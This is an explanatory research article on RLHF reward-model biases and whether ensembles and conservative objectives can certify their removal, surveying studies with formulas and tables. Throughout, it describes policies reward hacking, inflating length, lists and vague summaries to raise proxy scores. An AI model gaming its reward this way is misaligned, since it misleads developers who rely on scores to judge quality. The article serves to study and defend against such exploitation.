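# Can reward-model ensembles and conservative objectives certify that a bias has been removed?

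## What is a reward-model bias, and what would it mean to certify its removal?

Developers of chatbots usually finish training a language model on human judgements of its own answers. People can often tell which of two answers they like better, even though nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score that serves as the training signal. This score is called the proxy reward because developers maximise it in place of the true reward, which is what they actually want maximised.

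The proxy reward diverges from the true reward when the reward model has a bias, meaning that it relies on a feature, such as length, flattery or confident tone, that does not itself make a response better. Reward hacking is exploiting such errors to raise the proxy reward without raising the true reward. Developers who find a bias try to reduce the reward model's reliance on the feature by changing the data, the reward model or the reward. Such a change is called a mitigation, and developers then have to decide whether it worked.

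### From comparisons to a score

Each entry in a preference dataset holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The preferences can come from sources other than paid annotators. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets: WebGPT, where people compared long answers to questions; Stack, where upvotes on a technical forum determined the preferred answer; and RLCD, where a language model was prompted to write both a better and a worse reply.

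Most reward models learn from these pairs through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to one prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

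The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The data leave a deeper ambiguity because they record which response won but not why. If the winners tend to be both longer and better informed, a score that tracks length may fit the data as well as one that tracks information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that many reward functions can explain the same preferences, and that collecting more comparisons does not settle which is right.

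### From a score to a policy

The policy is the language model being trained, and the reference policy is the model it starts from. The simplest way to apply a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the language model's weights. The developer samples n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The usual objective is KL-regularised: it rewards a high score and charges for distance from the reference policy, with distance measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions over responses. Writing π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy, training seeks to maximise

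average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀),

where x is a prompt, y a response and β the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y given x) = π₀(y given x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward. Take two responses that the reference policy produces equally often, with scores two points apart. At β = 1 the higher-scoring one becomes about 7 times as likely as the other, and at β = 0.5 about 55 times. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies.

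Best-of-n sampling also has a KL divergence from the initial policy, conventionally calculated as log n − (n − 1)/n. It grows slowly with the number of samples, from about 6 nats (natural-log units) at n = 1,000 to about 10 at n = 60,000.

### Length, a feature both informative and exploitable

Longer answers are often better because they have room for more information. In the data of Singhal and colleagues, a rule that always picks the longer answer agrees with the recorded preference somewhat more often than chance. Reward models trained on the data rely on length much more than we would expect from that small advantage. The correlations below compare length and score across eight responses to the same prompt. "Balanced" refers to reward models trained after the researchers removed examples so that longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often.

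| Dataset | Accuracy of "longer wins" | Accuracy, standard | Correlation with length, standard | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation with length, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 52.6% | −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 61.9% | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 73.1% | 0.62 |

Optimisation then amplified the reliance on length. On WebGPT, reinforcement learning raised the average answer from 100 tokens (word fragments) to 230. To measure how much of the reward gain was due to length, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. Only 2 per cent of the gain remained on WebGPT, against 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack. The WebGPT figure needs some care because training lengthened answers so much that few bands held answers from both before and after. In a run with a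 heavier KL penalty, which kept answers shorter, 15 per cent of the gain remained.

Length is more than noise. When the same team replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length, simulated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to those of the starting model 56 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for ordinary training. The judges may themselves favour long answers. But the longest of eight samples won only 48 per cent of the time, despite being longer still, so training for length had changed something besides length.

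A mitigation that treats all reliance on length as error can thus throw away information. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) define length bias more narrowly, as the difference in reward that length produces when correctness is held fixed. They paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with a concise correct answer, averaging about 171 words, and with a padded version of it, averaging about 477. An unbiased reward model should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often in both cases, but none of the five models they tested did. An older model favoured padding. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, overshot and penalised padding, so that a short wrong answer could outscore a long correct one.

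### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

Overoptimisation is the stage of training or search when the proxy reward still rises but the true reward falls. Measuring it with people is expensive because every policy along the way needs fresh human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

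The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the best-of-n results fitted

gold reward = d(a − b·d),

with a and b constants for each proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/2b and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this form using samples up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance, and in effect only stopped training sooner, though the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

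Random error alone would not readily explain the fall in true reward. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed. Selecting for a higher proxy score then raises the true reward by less than the proxy on average (half as much if the two variances are equal), but never lowers it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, such as unusually long ones. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even when extra words add nothing. Length may also accompany quality only because informative answers tend to be long, in which case selecting for length can produce longer answers that are no more informative.

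The gold model is still the standard tool, and its limits apply to much of the evidence on ensembles. If a gold model overrated long answers, every proxy would learn the same error, and the experiment would count the longer answers as better. The experiment measures how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not whether the gold model matches what people want.

A more recent study asks how far a given amount of data can carry a policy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and searched with best-of-n up to 8,192. They prove, for a simplified setting with independent, normally distributed rewards, that the gain in true reward cannot exceed

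σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of the rewards, K the KL budget, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data-limited ceiling by only 37 per cent. In the experiments the peak gold reward did grow about as slowly as the square root of log M, although for the smallest proxy plain log M fitted almost as well. The labels in this theory come from the true reward, with random noise at most. It describes what scarce data cost, and a consistent preference for the wrong feature would come on top.

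### Where the test happens

An audit distribution is the fixed set of prompts and responses on which developers test a reward model or a mitigation. The policy-induced distribution consists of the responses the policy produces after it is optimised against the reward. The exponential reweighting makes the two distributions differ, most strongly where scores are highest, whether or not those scores are right.

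Suppose one response in a thousand from the reference policy has a quirk that inflates its score by 7β, and all other responses score the same. An audit of 500 reference responses has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no example of the quirk. But optimisation multiplies the odds of the quirk by exp(7), or roughly 1,100, so just over half of all responses have it afterwards.

### Three meanings of "removed"

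A report that a mitigation removed a length bias may mean that, on test data, the corrected reward no longer correlates with length. This is the easiest thing to measure, but it establishes little by itself. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data, the correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell nearly to chance. A lower correlation also doesn't reliably change the policy's behaviour. They also tried adding pairs in which a reply to the right prompt is preferred to a good reply to a different prompt. On RLCD this cut the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, yet the policy trained on the new reward wrote longer answers, at 112 tokens, up from 94.

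The report may instead mean that the trained policy no longer shows the feature to excess. This is better evidence because it comes from the policy-induced distribution, but an answer can be both shorter and worse. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to the reward, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped from 0.56 to 0.41 and the policy's stated confidence rose. They call this bias substitution.

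A developer presumably wants to claim that the true reward rose and no other bias grew. Lamparth and colleagues make this precise by comparing a policy optimised against the original reward with one optimised against the corrected reward. The mitigation succeeds if average true reward is higher under the corrected reward and the average level of every other spurious feature is unchanged, in practice to within a margin for noise. Both quantities must be measured on the policies' own responses. Because the criterion uses averages, a change that makes some answers much worse and others better can still satisfy it.

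### Defence and certificate

To certify a bias's removal here means to give evidence that, under stated assumptions, rules out failure at a stated level of confidence. The evidence must show that true reward rose and no other bias grew. A defence only lowers the chance of failure or its size. For example, a KL penalty can stop a policy from changing further before true reward has fallen far, but the policy may still be wordier than it should be.

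A simple statistical certificate illustrates what certifying a bias's removal requires. If 3,000 responses drawn independently from a finished policy contain no failures, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate on the sampled prompt distribution is below about 0.1 per cent. This requires a definition of failure, a reliable way to recognise one, and prompts that represent later use. The result applies only to that policy. Another round of training, a smaller β or a different reference policy produces different responses, so a new sample has to be checked.

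Failure is hard to define for biases because the definition requires a list of the features that might have grown. Lamparth and colleagues accept that even this comparison of the two policies supports only the claim of "no substitution within the measured panel". For example, a developer who tracks only length, flattery and confidence does not learn whether formatting has grown.

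## How do ensembles and conservative objectives work?

An ensemble seems to avoid the need to list every feature. Several reward models score the same response, and when one has an error that the others lack, their scores spread apart, whichever feature caused the error. A conservative objective uses this spread, called the ensemble's disagreement, to lower the scores of doubtful responses, so that the policy gains less by producing more of them. Both methods depend on the members having different errors, which developers have to arrange during training.

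### Making the members differ

Reward models trained identically on the same data would always give the same scores. Training each member on a separate share of the data would make their scores differ, but it would also make every member less accurate. For that reason, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained all five members of their ensemble on the full dataset with the same settings. They varied only the random seed for fine-tuning, the stage at which a pretrained language model becomes a reward model. The seed affects the order of the training data and the starting values of the head, a small final layer that turns the network's internal representation of a response into a score. Training five members takes five fine-tuning runs, which require much less compute than pretraining. In their tests, adding a fourth member still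 helped noticeably, but adding a fifth usually made little difference.

Members built this way all inherit whatever the pretrained model learned. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, therefore varied the pretraining too. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The pretraining seed determined the model's initial weights and the text sample it was trained on. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

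The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, accuracy on a summarisation task averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed more clearly when each was used to pick the best of 16 summaries. Two of the largest models picked the same summary 57 per cent of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40 per cent if they did not, compared with 6 per cent by chance. At the smallest size, the figures were 70 and 45 per cent. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore produces some diversity, and changing the pretraining seed produces more.

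Shared pretraining also hides part of the error. When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, its own average score rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Scores from reward models with the same pretraining run rose 89 per cent as much, but scores from those with other runs rose only 76 per cent as much. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would not detect this difference.

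Few developers can afford to pretrain a large model five times to build a reward ensemble. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, describe two designs that need only one pretrained Transformer, the large network that processes the text. In the linear-layer ensemble, all members share the Transformer and each has its own head. If the Transformer has M parameters and a head has L, k members need M + kL parameters instead of k(M + L). A head may have only a few thousand parameters, so five members need hardly more parameters than one, and a single pass through the Transformer serves them all.

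Sharing a Transformer limits how much the members can differ, because each head can only weigh the same internal features differently. If those features do not separate an informative long answer from a padded one, no head can separate them either. Freezing the Transformer makes the problem worse, because fitting a head to the Bradley-Terry model is then a convex problem. Heads trained to convergence on the same comparisons therefore end up alike wherever the data determine their weights.

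The other design gives each member a low-rank adapter (LoRA) as well as a head. An adapter leaves the pretrained weight matrices fixed and adds the product of two much thinner matrices to some of them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 adapter has about 65,500 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Members can form different internal features, although they all start from the same pretrained model. The adapters need little storage, but each member needs its own pass through the Transformer because its adapter changes the intermediate results. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues found LoRA ensembles more effective against reward hacking than linear-layer ensembles.

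| What varies | Cost of k members | Diversity it can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed | k pretraining runs, k fine-tuning runs, k passes per score | Different representations of language as well as different reward models |
| Fine-tuning seed | k fine-tuning runs, k passes per score | Different reward models from one pretrained model |
| LoRA adapter and head | One stored Transformer, k small adapters, k passes per score | Limited changes to one set of internal features |
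| Head only | One Transformer, k heads, one pass per score | Different weightings of one set of internal features |

### Merging the members into one model

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the policy produces, so scoring speed matters. Fu and Xue timed a four-member ensemble of 1.1-billion-parameter reward models at 1,544 milliseconds per batch, compared with 382 for a single model. Weight averaging avoids this slowdown. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model and averaged their corresponding weights to form a single network.

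Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless one, because many different arrangements of weights can compute the same function. Fine-tuning from a common pretrained model keeps the weights close together. On the team's test data, a blend of two reward models' weights was at least as accurate as the two models were on average. The team varied the data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and started the runs from different checkpoints of the earlier supervised training. They could not vary the pretraining seed, because the averaging only works when the reward models share a pretrained model.

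On a summarisation task, a policy trained against the averaged reward model won 79.4 per cent of comparisons with a policy trained against a single one. The large language model that had labelled the training preferences also judged these comparisons, so the win rate has the same weakness as a gold score. Weight averaging delayed reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Averaging ten reward models instead of six delayed the decline further without raising the peak.

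Ramé and colleagues explain the benefit of weight averaging with a simplified model in which each training run learns a feature with probability p. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature a weight proportional to p. Averaging the runs' weights makes this p², because it scales both the layer that extracts the feature and the layer that uses it by p. A quirk that one run in five learns keeps 20 per cent of its influence under score averaging and 4 per cent under weight averaging. To test the idea, the team swapped a quarter of the training labels. The weight-averaged reward model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than score averaging did and was more accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

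A feature that every run learns (p = 1) keeps all of its influence after weight averaging. Ramé and colleagues consider this a strength because they think these are the features likely to generalize to new data. But every run can also learn to rely on length, and weight averaging will then preserve that reliance while removing noise.

UMM-RM, the reward model of Fu and Xue, creates diversity within a single network. It starts as a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer has several parallel versions, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Fu and Xue make eight copies of each feed-forward layer they convert. One copy, the shared expert, always contributes with a weight of 0.75. The router divides the remaining 0.25 among two, four or six of the other seven. The copies become different during training on preferences, and Fu and Xue then merge them into one ordinary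 layer by taking a weighted average. The shared expert keeps its weight in the merger, and a short calibration on 1,000 preference pairs sets the weights of the others. Training takes about two hours, compared with one for an ordinary reward model and four for the four-member ensemble, and the merged model scores responses as fast as an ordinary one.

Fu and Xue then compared the resulting policies, with GPT-4.1 nano as judge. The version with six active experts won 36.4 per cent of comparisons against a policy trained on a single reward model and lost 21.3 per cent, with the rest tied. Against a policy trained on an ensemble that averages its members' scores, it won 22.0 per cent and lost 17.6 per cent. The version with four active experts did worse than the averaging ensemble, winning 11.8 per cent and losing 17.1 per cent. The advantage over averaging is therefore small and depends on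 the number of active experts, and the networks tested had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The gold score still fell from its peak during training. The experts start as identical copies and learn from the same comparisons, so all of them can learn a bias present in those comparisons.

WARM and UMM-RM each produce one score per response, so they take little compute to run. But with only one score, there is no disagreement to measure, so a conservative objective needs the separate scores of an ordinary ensemble.

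### The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores r₁, …, rₖ that k members give one response:

mean = (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k

WCO = min(r₁, …, rₖ)

UWO = mean − λ · [(r₁ − mean)² + … + (rₖ − mean)²] / k

Worst-case optimisation (WCO) uses the lowest score from any ensemble member. Uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) subtracts a multiple λ of the variance of the members' scores from their mean. The mean alone is not conservative, because one member that greatly overrates a response can raise it. In one set of experiments, WCO and UWO both reduced overoptimisation, and a λ of 0.5 worked best for best-of-n sampling. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation.

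Coste and colleagues state that, under WCO, the policy will not overoptimise as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. This condition guarantees slightly less than that. If it holds for every response, the WCO score never exceeds the true reward, but the true reward can still fall while the WCO score rises. For example, one answer might have a true reward of 5 but a lowest score of 1, because one member underrates it, while another has a true reward of 3 and a lowest score of 2. Neither lowest score exceeds the true reward, but WCO prefers the second answer, which is worse. The ensemble's scores also can't establish whether the condition holds, because that requires knowing the true reward.

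Taking the minimum also requires all members to score from the same zero point. Training fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so each member can add its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. If one member's scores are all ten points below the rest, the minimum is always that member's score, and the other members have no effect. These constants don't change how the mean ranks responses to a prompt, because they shift every response equally. But they can distort the variance by exaggerating or masking real differences between members. Eisenstein and colleagues solve the problem during training with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls all members towards the same zero.

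The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a λ that suits one ensemble may be far too large for another.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single expression. They replace the score of a response with a probability distribution p over possible scores. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score a probability of 1/k. They then imagine an opponent who may exchange p for a less favourable distribution Q but pays β for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The response gets whatever score is left after the opponent's best move:

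effective reward = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β · KL(Q, p)].

To find the minimum, let E stand for the average under p, let Z = E[exp(−r/β)], and define

Q*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β) / Z.

Writing out the KL divergence between Q and Q* shows that, for every Q,

average of r under Q + β · KL(Q, p) = β · KL(Q, Q*) − β · log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal. The opponent therefore does best with Q = Q*, which leaves

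effective reward = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)].

The formula for Q* resembles the one for the best policy under a KL penalty, but with the sign reversed. The opponent therefore moves probability towards ensemble members that give low scores, whereas the policy moves it towards responses that get high scores.

At a very small β the opponent can move almost for free and puts all the probability on the lowest score. Calling that score m and taking it out of the average gives

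effective reward = m − β · log E[exp(−(r − m)/β)].

The average in this expression lies between 1/k and 1, so the effective reward lies between the lowest score, m, and m + β · log k. With five members and β = 0.1, the effective reward is at most 0.16 above the lowest score. As β goes to zero, it approaches the lowest score, which is the reward WCO uses.

At a large β moving is too expensive, and the effective reward approaches the mean. To see how it approaches, replace exp(−r/β) with 1 − r/β + r²/(2β²). Averaging, taking the logarithm and keeping terms up to 1/β² gives −mean/β + variance/(2β²). Multiplying by −β then gives

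effective reward ≈ mean − variance/(2β).

This is UWO with λ = 1/(2β). The result is exact if the scores are normally distributed. Other distributions add further terms, the first of which is the third central moment divided by 6β². That term is positive when one score lies far above the rest.

Using the mean score ignores uncertainty. WCO uses only the lowest score, which suits a reward model that could be wrong by any amount. UWO suits scores that spread roughly symmetrically around their average. Theoretical work on pessimism goes further than WCO by taking the worst case over a whole set of reward functions that fit the data.

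Hahami and colleagues also propose setting λ to 1/(2β) by default, where β is the coefficient of the KL penalty already used in training. The derivation does not require this default, which comes from setting the separate penalties on the policy and the opponent equal for simplicity. Experiments have used much smaller values of λ. In a reinforcement-learning test with a KL penalty of 0.01, Coste and colleagues set λ to 0.1, where the default would be 50. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may be compensating for variances that do not match the real uncertainty. An ensemble of five members also estimates the variance poorly, with a typical relative error of 71 per cent.

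The same paper shows that a Bayesian average over the possible rewards gives β · log E[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean, so uncertainty raises the score. The conservative version lowers the score instead, a choice made to guard against errors that the policy might exploit.

### Three answers and five members

Suppose five members score three answers to one prompt. Answer A is sound. One member scores answer B too high. Answer C is worse than A but exploits a bias that all five members share. In the table, λ is 0.5, which corresponds to β = 1.

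| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | WCO | Variance | UWO | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.004 | 1.998 | 1.998 |
| B | 7, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 5.76 | −0.68 | 1.22 |
| C | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.004 | 2.998 | 2.998 |

The mean ranks B above A because of a single score of 7. WCO ranks A higher, as does UWO for any λ above about 0.035. The full formula also ranks A higher unless β exceeds about 13, where it behaves much like the mean.

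UWO gives B a score of −0.68, although no member scored it below 1, so no weighted average of the five scores could be that low. The formula behind UWO assumes a symmetric spread, but here the whole spread comes from one high score, which UWO penalises as heavily as a low one. Hahami and colleagues point out the same effect at small β in an example with ten members. The penalty does no harm when the outlier is wrong, but it would also lower the score of a good answer that only one member rated highly.

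Weight averaging would probably reject B too. In the simplified model of Ramé and colleagues, if one of five members gives a feature 6 points, the averaged model gives it 6/25, or 0.24. B would then score 1.24, well below A.

C scores highest under all three rules and under the full formula. C's scores are A's scores with one point added to each. Adding the same amount e to every member's score raises the mean and the minimum by e and leaves the variance unchanged. The effective reward also rises by e, because exp(−e/β) factors out of the average. So no choice of λ or β can reverse the preference for C, and neither can adding more members with the same bias. If the reference policy produced A and C equally often, training at β = 1 would make C about 2.7 times as likely as A under each of these rules.

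One member without the bias may not be enough either. Suppose the fifth member scores C at 1.5 instead of 3.0. WCO now rejects C, since 1.5 is below A's lowest score of 1.9. UWO still gives C a score of 2.52, because the other four scores keep the mean at 2.7 and the variance penalty subtracts only 0.18. UWO would reject C at this λ only if the fifth member scored it below 0.5.

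## How much reward hacking do ensembles prevent, and what survives them?

In the five-member example, the conservative rules rejected an answer that one member overrated, but no rule rejected an answer that all five overrated. How much an ensemble helps in practice therefore depends on how often its members make the same mistake. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by optimising responses against an ensemble and then judging them with a separate measure of quality. The test misses any error that the measure shares with the ensemble, so the choice of measure matters as much as the ensemble's design.

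### Ensembles against a gold reward model (2023)

Coste and colleagues published the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in October 2023. They repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion, and the gold model had 7 billion. The starting policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the answer that the gold model scored higher counted as preferred. Human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons, so the team made a second dataset with 25 per cent of the labels wrong. The trained reward models agreed with 60 to 75 per cent of held-out labels.

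For best-of-n sampling, the team sampled up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours on an A100 graphics processor. With 44-million-parameter reward models, a five-member ensemble raised the final gold score over the average single reward model by about 30 per cent when the labels were clean and about 75 per cent when they were noisy. WCO and UWO showed no overoptimisation in either case, but the ensemble mean did when the labels were noisy.

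These percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on where the reward scale has its zero, which the Bradley-Terry formula does not fix. Win rates avoid this problem. With noisy labels, the answer chosen by the ensemble had a higher gold score than the one chosen by a single reward model about 58 per cent of the time, whichever of the three rules the team used. With the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the figure was 72 per cent for the mean and 74 per cent for UWO.

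The team then ran a harder test, reinforcement learning, using 3,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF. Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that the final gold score was lower. The choice of rule also mattered more than in best-of-n. With the smallest reward models and noisy labels, policies trained on the mean beat those trained on a single reward model only 51 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for UWO.

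When the policy was trained on the ensemble's mean score, the variance of the members' scores rose to between 2.5 and 3 times its initial value. Under uncertainty-weighted optimisation (UWO) with noisy labels, it rose by only about 20 per cent. Training on the mean apparently let the policy move towards answers that some members overrated, while UWO's variance penalty lowered the reward for such answers.

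The team also extended the noisy-label runs to 10,000 steps with the small KL penalty. The ensemble policies stayed near their best gold score, and the team concluded that ensembles remove the need to stop training early.

Among the study's 44-million-parameter reward models, the one with the highest error on held-out comparisons did not overoptimise, while others with lower errors did. A developer who audited these models with an ordinary accuracy test would have chosen the wrong one.

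### What a synthetic gold reward can test

The gold-model experiment can show how an ensemble handles errors from small reward models, limited data, random seeds and random mistakes in the labels. The gold model supplies both the labels and the final score, so the experiment cannot show how an ensemble handles a consistent bias in human judgement.

The added noise does not fill this gap. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, the answer with the higher gold score still wins 75 per cent of comparisons, so the noise weakens every preference but reverses none. Real annotators can also err in a consistent direction. Suppose they judge by quality in three-quarters of comparisons and simply pick the longer answer in the rest. Between two equally good answers, the longer one then wins

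0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 62.5 per cent

of the time. A reward model that fits these choices gives the longer answer a lead of log(0.625/0.375), or about 0.51 points. Every member of an ensemble trained on the same comparisons can learn this lead. At β = 0.1 it multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 165.

The sample answers that Coste and colleagues printed show flaws that the gold score may miss. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model repeated in sentence after sentence that the airport was a major hub. The policy trained with UWO avoided this repetition, but it took about 100 words to answer and placed the airport 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. When asked for an analogy for cloud computing, the UWO policy used the phrase "quickly and easily" four times in one paragraph. Two prompts are only anecdotal evidence,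 and a 1.4-billion-parameter model may not have learned where the airport is. But the study took these answers from the runs with the strongest final results, and a reader would probably not call them good.

### Human preferences and different pretraining runs (2023)

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion two months later. They tested five-member ensembles on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. The reward models for the first two tasks were trained on human preferences, and those for the third were trained on pairs of texts labelled by whether one follows from the other.

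The team measured quality with two evaluators. One was a larger T5 model fine-tuned on the same data as the reward models. The other was PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google language model that had not seen that data and chose the better of two responses.

As reinforcement learning trained the policy to summarize Reddit posts, the reward models' rankings of its outputs increasingly diverged, especially when the KL penalty was small and the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

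An ensemble can use these differences. The table covers reward models with 3 billion parameters and shows how often the larger T5 model preferred the selected response to one from the reference policy.

| Reward used for selection | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, minimum | 86.8% | 78.8% |
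| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Every ensemble beat the single reward model, and varying the pretraining seed helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed. PaLM 2 also rated single reward models significantly worse on both Reddit summaries and assistant replies. Its ratings showed a significant advantage for different pretraining seeds on the summaries, but no significant difference between the kinds of ensemble on the replies.

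The minimum did slightly worse than the mean throughout this table, but slightly better on Reddit summaries with the smallest reward models, where individual scores were probably less reliable. Hahami and colleagues think the minimum does worse because it discards information.

During reinforcement learning, the ensembles delayed overoptimisation. The next table shows the average score that the larger T5 model gave to assistant replies after training the policy against the smallest reward models, which have 220 million parameters each. Each ensemble averages its members' scores, and a smaller β allows the policy to move further from the reference policy.

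| KL penalty β | Single reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

At β = 0.1 the ensembles made little difference, because the policy stayed too close to its starting point to exploit much. At 0.025 the single reward model produced a far worse policy than it had at 0.1, and the fine-tuning ensemble did little better. The pretraining ensemble had also fallen from its peak but kept most of its gain. With larger reward models, the peak came at a lower β. At 3 billion parameters, both ensembles were still improving at β = 0.01, where the pretraining ensemble reached 2.65 and the single reward model 2.25.

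These scores may still overstate the ensembles' performance, because the T5 evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members. Evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking. Its win rates fell as the policies moved away from the reference policy, in cases where the T5 evaluator's scores had not fallen. PaLM 2's judgements may also be biased, but they did not come from the same preference data.

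Several differences could explain why Coste and colleagues saw overoptimisation disappear while Eisenstein and colleagues did not. Coste's team used labels from a gold model, while Eisenstein's used mostly human preferences. Eisenstein's team also trained a separate policy to near convergence at each value of β, and they point out that a policy observed partway through training may not yet have fully exploited the reward. Training length is a less likely explanation, though, because the 10,000-step runs by Coste's team stayed stable. The tasks, models and reward scales also differed, and neither study isolates the cause.

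### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then read the outputs and looked for ways the trained policies had departed from the preference data. They found five, all of which persisted with an ensemble that averaged the scores of reward models from different pretraining runs. Each reward model had 770 million parameters.

In the preference data, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After training, lists made up about half of the replies from the ensemble policy and from policies trained on three of the members individually. The raw frequencies did not suggest that annotators liked lists, so a developer who searched the data for features more common in preferred replies would probably have missed this bias.

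The Reddit summaries doubled in length under the ensemble, and so did the longest passage they copied directly from the post. Annotators had preferred slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, but training pushed both features far beyond anything in the preference data. Singhal and colleagues found the same length bias with single reward models.

On news articles, the policy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. A vague summary makes fewer claims that could contradict the article, so the reward models may have correctly scored these summaries as consistent with their sources. If so, the fault lies in a reward that measured only consistency, and adding more reward models trained for the same purpose cannot fix it. Ensembles brought only small gains on this task, and varying the pretraining seed helped little more than varying the fine-tuning seed. The team attributes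 this to every reward model leading the policy to the same simple strategy of writing less.

In the Reddit results, the pretraining ensemble improved the policy's score but left a length bias in place. At the penalty used for the length measurements, the policy trained on the ensemble scored 2.04 with the larger T5 evaluator, compared with 1.43 for policies trained on single reward models, yet its summaries still doubled in length. A developer would therefore have been wrong to take the higher score as evidence that an earlier length correction had worked.

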